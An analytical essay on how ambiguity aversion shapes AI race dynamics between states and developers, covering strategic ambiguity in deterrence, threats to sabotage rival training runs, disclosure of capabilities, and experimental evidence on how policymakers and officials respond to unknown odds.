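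Suppose America will decide whether to defend Taiwan by drawing a ball from an urn of 100, and everyone knows only that between 20 and 80 of the balls mean "defend". For China, the worst credible case is an 80% chance of American intervention. For Taiwan, it is 20%. If America flipped a fair coin instead, both would plan for 50%, and any other known probability would also give them the same expectation. Game theorists use the term "Ellsberg games" for games in which players may deliberately act with unknown probabilities like this.

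The advantage depends on how averse to ambiguity the two audiences are. If both followed α-maxmin with an α of 0.75, China would plan for a 65% chance of intervention and Taiwan for 35%. If both took the midpoint, the urn would work no better than the coin.

A government creates doubt about whether it will go to war through silence and inconsistent statements, not by leaving the decision to an urn, and its rivals can try to work out the odds from its interests. German leaders apparently tried this with Britain in 1914 and guessed wrong. Benson (2012), in *Understanding the Design of Security Commitments*, calls Britain's commitments perhaps the most famous example of vague commitments being blamed for war.

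Stanca and Porcellacchia add that an ambiguous pledge works only for a power sufficiently stronger than its competitor. If the two are nearly equal, the protected state could seek the competitor's protection instead, so its defender must commit firmly. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that moral hazard can also be useful, because an ally with extra resources is more willing to fight back, which may itself deter an attacker. In that case, a clear pledge could deter better than a vague one.

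The argument for an ambiguous pledge applies only partly to threats to sabotage AI projects. Such a threat targets a rival and needn't protect an ally, so there may be no moral hazard for vagueness to reduce.

### Where is the line for sabotage?

A vague threshold can make a rival more cautious than a precise one. Suppose a state threatens to sabotage any training run above a certain size, and its rival thinks the limit could be anywhere from 10 to 30 times the size of today's largest run. A maxmin rival that fears sabotage above all would stay below 10 times. If the state announced a limit of 20 times, the rival could safely go twice as far. Thomas Schelling made a related case for carefully managed uncertainty in a 1959 paper for RAND. An article in War Room, a US Army War College publication, applies his argument to Taiwan.

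Deliberate vagueness restrains a rival only if the rival is sure that stopping will keep it safe. If the rival thinks the limit might be below today's largest training run, its worst case is being sabotaged whatever it does. It then gains nothing by holding back and has a reason to hide its project or attack first. A state that wants to use vagueness should therefore be clear about what it will tolerate and vague only about what happens beyond that.

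Hendrycks and colleagues want clear steps of escalation for their deterrence regime, and the debate over Taiwan suggests that defining them would take a lot of work. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* says a switch to clarity would require the United States to define which events trigger a response, what it promises to do, and how it would back up the promise. It singles out blockades and "gray-zone" cases as particular concerns. AI has many gray areas too, such as when a company makes its existing model far more capable without another large training run.

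### Is a race safer when capabilities are public?

Secrecy about frontier models also affects how carefully developers build them. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model two developers that trade safety for speed. The draft starts from a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each developer's performance is its capability minus its spending on safety. The best performer always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

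Under those rules, publicity can be dangerous. Suppose both developers know that one has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.8, and that the laggard would abandon all safety to win. The leader can then stay ahead only by keeping its safety level below about 0.1, which means about a 90% chance of disaster. If the laggard's capability were 0.3, the leader could raise its safety level to about 0.6 and still win, and the chance of disaster would be about 40%. So developers cut corners when they learn that they are close, but can take more care if they learn that the gap is wide.

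Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was often more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery and colleagues show that this holds only in highly decisive races, where a tiny lead guarantees victory. They argue that real technology races involve more luck. If a small lead only slightly improves the odds, cutting corners achieves less, and public knowledge generally makes the race safer. The race also becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness contributes more to the risk, partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

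The developers in Emery and colleagues' model know the distribution from which capabilities are drawn, so they too face risk rather than ambiguity. In the simple example, ambiguity aversion would strengthen the case for disclosing capabilities. A maxmin leader with a capability of 0.9 that finds any rival capability from 0.3 to 0.8 credible would plan for 0.8 and accept a 90% chance of disaster, even if the rival's capability were actually 0.3. Disclosure could only make this leader safer. But the example leaves out what the laggard learns, and a laggard that discovers how far behind it is might turn to sabotage.

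Secrecy about strength is also a greater obstacle to a settlement than secrecy about costs. Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, study bargaining procedures in which either side can reject a deal and fight. They prove that some of these procedures always avoid war if the odds of victory are known and each side is unsure only how much fighting would cost the other. But if the sides are unsure of each other's strength and the costs of fighting are low, no such procedure always avoids war.

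Suppose two sides in an AI race, A and B, have linear utility and would each lose 5% of the total by racing. If the odds are known to be even, both prefer an even split to racing, no matter how much more than 5% the other might lose. Now suppose A knows whether its chance of winning is 0.8 or 0.2, while B considers the two equally likely. A strong A, with a 0.8 chance, needs at least 75% to settle, and a weak A would claim to be strong, so a deal that always prevents a race must give A at least 75% either way. That leaves B at most 25%, which it would refuse because it expects 45% from racing. Each side would have to lose at least 15% by racing before both would accept the same deal whether A is strong or weak.

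If B followed the maxmin rule, it would accept, because in its worst case A is strong and racing is worth only 15% to B. A's secrecy would therefore prevent a race with an ambiguity-averse rival, but the rival would get a much smaller share, even when A was weak.

### Revealing only selected facts

Eric Drexler proposes a middle course between secrecy and openness in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Under what he calls structured transparency, rivals would verify agreed facts about each other's weapons systems without seeing sensitive details. For example, technical benchmarks could confirm that a system stays within its limits without exposing how it works. Rivals could keep other secrets within this framework, an arrangement he calls constrained opacity.

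The earlier table suggests which facts to disclose. In its third row, the rival hides both its intentions and the location of its data centres, and the maxmin party races. If inspectors could confirm that the rival had no secret project large enough to break the settlement, without publishing where its data centres were, the lowest credible chance that the rival keeps its promise might return to 0.3. The settlement would then score 1.11, racing 0.80 and prevention 0.75. Full openness would be worse because it would also make the data centres easier to attack.

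Deciding whether to reveal who is ahead is harder. Fey and Ramsay's results favour disclosure, because hidden strength obstructs a deal. But Drexler warns that a side that sees it is losing might take extreme measures, and Forethought expects a deal to be easier before a leader emerges. If both sides are equally ignorant of their chances, neither has private information to misrepresent, so keeping both uncertain about who is ahead does less harm than letting only one side know.

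Drexler's plan also depends on software that both sides trust. He expects AI to make provably secure software possible first and selective verification soon afterwards. A settlement signed before then would have to rely on cruder inspections. He also notes that vagueness one culture accepts can look like deception to another.

A rival could also draw conclusions from what a state chooses to show, just as the big power in Baliga and Sjöström's model grows suspicious of a small power that reveals its weapons. A maxmin rival would assume the worst about anything the other side refused to reveal. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on which facts to disclose before either knew what the inspections would find, so that keeping the rest secret wouldn't look like an admission.

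## Are the people who would decide ambiguity averse?

The hope that ambiguity will restrain an AI race assumes that the people in charge dislike ambiguity. Experiments suggest that many people do, though usually mildly, and that some prefer ambiguity when they expect to lose.

### Gains, losses and long shots

Ellsberg's bets offered gains at moderate odds, and most later experiments copied them. According to *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Ellsberg suspected that the results might reverse for unlikely events, and several later studies confirmed this for events with a 10% to 30% chance.

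In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested the broader prediction that people avoid ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses but seek it about unlikely gains and likely losses. They took this prediction from earlier work, including Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015).

The experiment had 501 participants with an average age of about 25. Each started with €20 and made one kind of bet for real money. They could bet on a chip from a bag with a known mix of colours or from one with an unknown mix. Before learning the task, they picked the winning or losing colour for the unknown bag, so nobody could rig it against them. With two possible colours, the chance of drawing that colour was about one half, and with ten it was about one in ten.

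After this direct choice, participants compared the unknown bag with nine known bags. This gave each person's *matching probability*, the known chance they considered as good as the unknown one. A matching probability shows ambiguity aversion if it is below the neutral value for a gain or above it for a loss.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Median matching probability, everyone | Median matching probability, non-neutral people |
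|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The last column fits the prediction in every row. But it covers only 16 to 26 people per bet, because 63% to 78% of participants gave answers consistent with not caring about ambiguity. Some of them may have been slightly averse, since the nine choices couldn't detect small differences. In the full sample, only the first bet showed clear aversion. The published version of the paper has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018).

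Results from other experiments differ on how common the pattern is. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found it in two experiments about stock indices, which are closer to real decisions than coloured chips. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains everywhere and much weaker aversion, rather than ambiguity seeking, for losses. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, found that a large majority of their subjects were ambiguity neutral and few were averse.

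The matching probabilities can also be roughly compared with the decision rules in earlier sections. If a participant finds every mix in the two-colour bag credible, a bet on it is worth 1 − α under α-maxmin. The median of 0.48 for all participants then implies an α of 0.52, and the median of 0.43 for the non-neutral group implies an α of 0.57. In the running example with linear utility, parties with these values of α would demand 49% and 46% of the total to settle, while parties using maxmin would accept 20%.

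This conversion depends on what participants thought was in the bag. If they found only chances from 0.4 to 0.6 credible, the same answers imply α values of 0.60 and 0.85, and demands of 44% and 29%. Even an α of 0.85 is too low to make a party abandon the doubtful settlement, which requires about 0.89, or rank preventive action first, which requires 0.96. These α values are medians, and an individual leader could be far more averse.

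### Treating unknown chances as nearly even

Much of this pattern could come from *ambiguity insensitivity*, the tendency to treat unknown probabilities as closer to one half than the evidence suggests. Someone who does this overstates small chances and understates large ones. An ambiguous bet then looks attractive when it offers a small chance of a gain and frightening when it carries a small chance of a loss.

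Researchers can measure insensitivity by finding a person's matching probabilities for events of different likelihoods and fitting a straight line to them. The slope is 1 for someone who responds fully to likelihood and 0 for someone who treats every unknown chance the same. The usual index of insensitivity is 1 minus the slope.

For the gains in the table, the median matching probability rises from 0.12 to 0.48 as the likelihood rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The slope is 0.36/0.4, or 0.9, so insensitivity (1 minus the slope) is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the non-neutral group. These figures are only illustrative, because different people made the two bets.

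Insensitivity doesn't explain everything, because it would leave a chance of one half unchanged. The non-neutral group's matching probability for an even chance of winning was 0.43, which shows some real aversion. It was also 0.43 for an even chance of losing, which shows ambiguity seeking.

Insensitivity is hard to recognise in a real decision. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and other accounts say he concluded it was roughly a coin flip. That could be insensitivity, but averaging the estimates would give much the same answer.

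### A party that expects to lose

Suppose one side in the running example thinks its chance of winning is somewhere between 0 and 0.4. With linear utility, a maxmin party would accept almost any guaranteed share. An expected-utility maximizer using the midpoint would demand 20%. An ambiguity-seeking party with an α of 0.25 would demand 30%, because it gives more weight to the high end of the range than to the low end.

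The closest match among Kocher and colleagues' bets offered a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing €10. About 67% of participants chose the unknown bag, including 11 of the 13 who weren't close to neutral. Kocher and colleagues call this the only robust result among the bets that mixed gains and losses. When a win and a loss of €10 were equally likely, only 34% chose the unknown bag.

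So leaders may be wary of ambiguity when the race looks even but welcome it when the race looks nearly lost. This would make a settlement harder to reach, because a weak party would refuse modest offers that maxmin predicts it would accept.

The effect reverses if the settlement is the ambiguous option. In the earlier example where the rival may cheat, a party that judges every option by its most favourable odds values the settlement at 3.7, racing at 3.2 and prevention at 1. It therefore accepts the settlement, whereas a maxmin party attacks. A weak party that likes ambiguity might demand more from a firm deal but also be less willing to strike first.

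Much of the answer depends on what the leaders count as a loss. An even settlement is an enormous gain compared with the 10 units that each side holds today. A leader who already regards half of the future as theirs would see racing at poor odds as a likely loss of almost 5,000 units. The experiments gave everyone €20 as the starting point for measuring gains and losses, but nobody can set that starting point for a government.

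### Climate negotiators

Most participants in these experiments were students. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Of these, 43 were negotiators, including three heads of delegation. The others came mainly from campaign groups and research. Berger and Bosetti also gave the same tasks to 189 university students in a laboratory.

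Participants chose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an uncertain one, or said they were indifferent. They could pick the colour they bet on. One uncertain urn was Ellsberg's, with 100 balls in an unknown mix. For another, one expert said all the balls were red and a second said all were black. The instructions described both experts as having excellent track records.

| | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the uncertain urn |
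|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers, unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| Students, unknown mix | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9% |
| Policymakers, conflicting experts | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Students, conflicting experts | 62% | 31% | 6% |

The policymakers were less ambiguity averse than the students, but most still avoided the urn with an unknown mix. About half also avoided the urn whose mix experts disagreed about, and these were usually the same people who avoided the unknown mix. The result for conflicting experts is more relevant to AI, because a leader would hear from advisers who disagree.

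The experiment used a third urn to test whether ambiguity aversion comes from poor arithmetic. A coin toss determined whether its balls would be all red or all black, so the chance of winning was exactly one half. Of the 80 policymakers, 41 correctly treated it as equivalent to the known urn. More than half of those 41 were still averse to the unknown mix. This weakens Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument, based on Halevy's experiment, that ambiguity-averse people are mostly making mistakes with probabilities. However, policymakers who got the coin-toss urn right were more likely to be neutral about ambiguity.

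The Paris experiment tested only bets that offered gains at roughly even odds, where other experiments most often find aversion. It also recorded which urn people preferred but not by how much, so its results don't separate strong preferences from slight ones, which would rarely change the decision in a race.

Berger and Bosetti cite earlier studies that found ambiguity aversion among business owners, trade union leaders, farmers, managers, and actuaries. The studies of managers and actuaries include Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989). The findings on business owners and managers are some reason to think that company leaders dislike ambiguity too.

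Valentina Bosetti and other colleagues ran a larger study at the same conference, with 217 participants from more than 100 countries, and reported it in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017). Participants gave probabilities for how much the world would warm by 2100, and then saw projections from climate models. The study measured how they revised their beliefs, not how much they disliked ambiguity.

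### National security officials

Military officers and intelligence officials would probably have more influence than climate negotiators over a decision to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) studied 407 national security officials taking advanced military courses. About 62% were active-duty American officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels or their naval equivalents. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department.

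The officials read about fictional operations and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Some saw the analysts' estimates in words and others saw them in numbers. In one version of a hostage rescue, for example, some read that it was "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location, and others read that the probability was 65%. If officials are ambiguity averse and find numbers more reliable than words, those who saw numbers should be more supportive of acting.

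In one group of 199 officials, the numbers had the opposite effect, lowering average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raising support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, and the numbers made no significant overall difference. Among 1,458 members of the public recruited online, numbers reduced support by an average of 0.45 points.

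The results count against a simple prediction from ambiguity aversion, but they don't show that officials like ambiguity. An analyst's 65% is still a judgment, unlike the known odds of a draw from an urn, and some readers may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. Vague language still made action more attractive to some of them, so an adviser who calls a sabotage operation "likely to succeed" might win more support for it than one who gives a figure.

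In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. They were generally overconfident, and more so when they answered in numbers instead of words. This effect was strongest among the least accurate participants.

Overconfidence matters here because people can only dislike ambiguity they notice. Even maxmin leaders can't reach a deal if each takes too narrow a range of odds seriously, as the earlier example of two optimistic rivals showed. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often overstate the precision of their information, which can make war more likely. He finds this overconfidence most common when leaders have no combat experience, or when the people in charge of diplomacy don't help make the estimates.

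The range of odds that leaders take seriously may be easier to change than their attitude to ambiguity. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports on 1,894 national security officials and finds that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. If training like this widened the range that leaders considered, even a mild dislike of ambiguity would affect their choices more.

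### Are cautious states averse to ambiguity or to risk?

The history of wars avoids some problems of experiments, because the stakes were real and governments made the decisions. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) argues that states are, on average, more prudent when a war's outcome is more uncertain.

The measure of uncertainty covers more than the two potential opponents, since other states might join in. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*, uncertainty is highest when many states have similar power, so any of them could change the result by taking sides. A rise in this measure from the 10th to the 90th percentile lowers the estimated probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%, with other factors held constant. The regional version of the measure gives a similar but less reliable result.

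The review describes this as "ambiguity-averse state behavior", but ordinary risk aversion could explain it just as well. A measure based on how evenly power is spread would be high even if every government knew its odds were fifty-fifty. In the running example with logarithmic utility, a party with a known 0.9 chance of winning demands far more to settle than one with a known even chance, though neither faces any ambiguity.

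Even a state with linear utility has more reason to attack when it is nearly sure to win. To find ambiguity aversion, researchers would have to compare crises where the odds are similar but the evidence about them differs in quality. Part of Bas and Schub's theory concerns how hard it is to predict what other states will do, which is closer to ambiguity, but the figures don't separate that difficulty from the even balance of power.

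The finding may also apply less to AI, because it depends on third parties who could join a war and reverse its result. If only the United States and China were close to a decisive advantage, other countries might be unable to reverse the result, although allies that supply chips or host data centres would still matter.

Theory doesn't always predict that uncertainty makes governments cautious, either. In the bargaining model of *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, the government guarantees peace when uncertainty is low but prefers to risk war when it is high. So greater uncertainty can lead one government to risk war even if it makes states more careful on average.

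### From urns to AI decisions

None of these studies measures the choice between racing and settling, and the most obvious difference is the stakes. In Paris, only one participant in 50 played for real money, so a correct bet was worth €1 on average. The officers judged imaginary operations. Ambiguity aversion may be stronger when the stakes are higher, as the multiplier rule implies, but these experiments can't show whether people would be more cautious when the prize is dominance.

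Governments and companies also make such decisions in groups. In the Paris sample, 57.5% of people were averse to the unknown urn. If a committee of nine such people voted independently and decided by simple majority, there would be about a 68% chance that most members were averse. Real committees aren't random samples, and members influence each other. Leaders also choose their advisers, so a few confident people could convince the group that the odds are known, and members' aversion to ambiguity would then not affect the decision.

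Accountability could push leaders toward or away from ambiguous options. A leader who has to justify a failure afterwards may prefer an option with defensible odds, even without a personal dislike of ambiguity. But one who expects to lose office for coming second may have little to lose by gambling. Friedman and colleagues describe how advisers may prefer vague estimates because they can reinterpret them later to avoid blame. Participants in the experiments didn't have to answer to voters, shareholders or a superior for their choices.

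Simulations come closer to the real setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing towards transformative AI. The sessions often ended with one of two national blocs using military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Teams struggled to cooperate, and even when they agreed to slow down and work on safety, they had difficulty establishing trust and often deceived each other.

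The losing bloc's attacks look like prevention chosen by maxmin reasoning, but other explanations fit just as well. An expected-utility maximizer might attack if it thought defeat was nearly certain, and an ambiguity seeker might attack because nobody knew whether the attack would work. No one recorded what odds the players had in mind. The account also relies on three facilitators' recollections, and the players risked nothing by starting a war.
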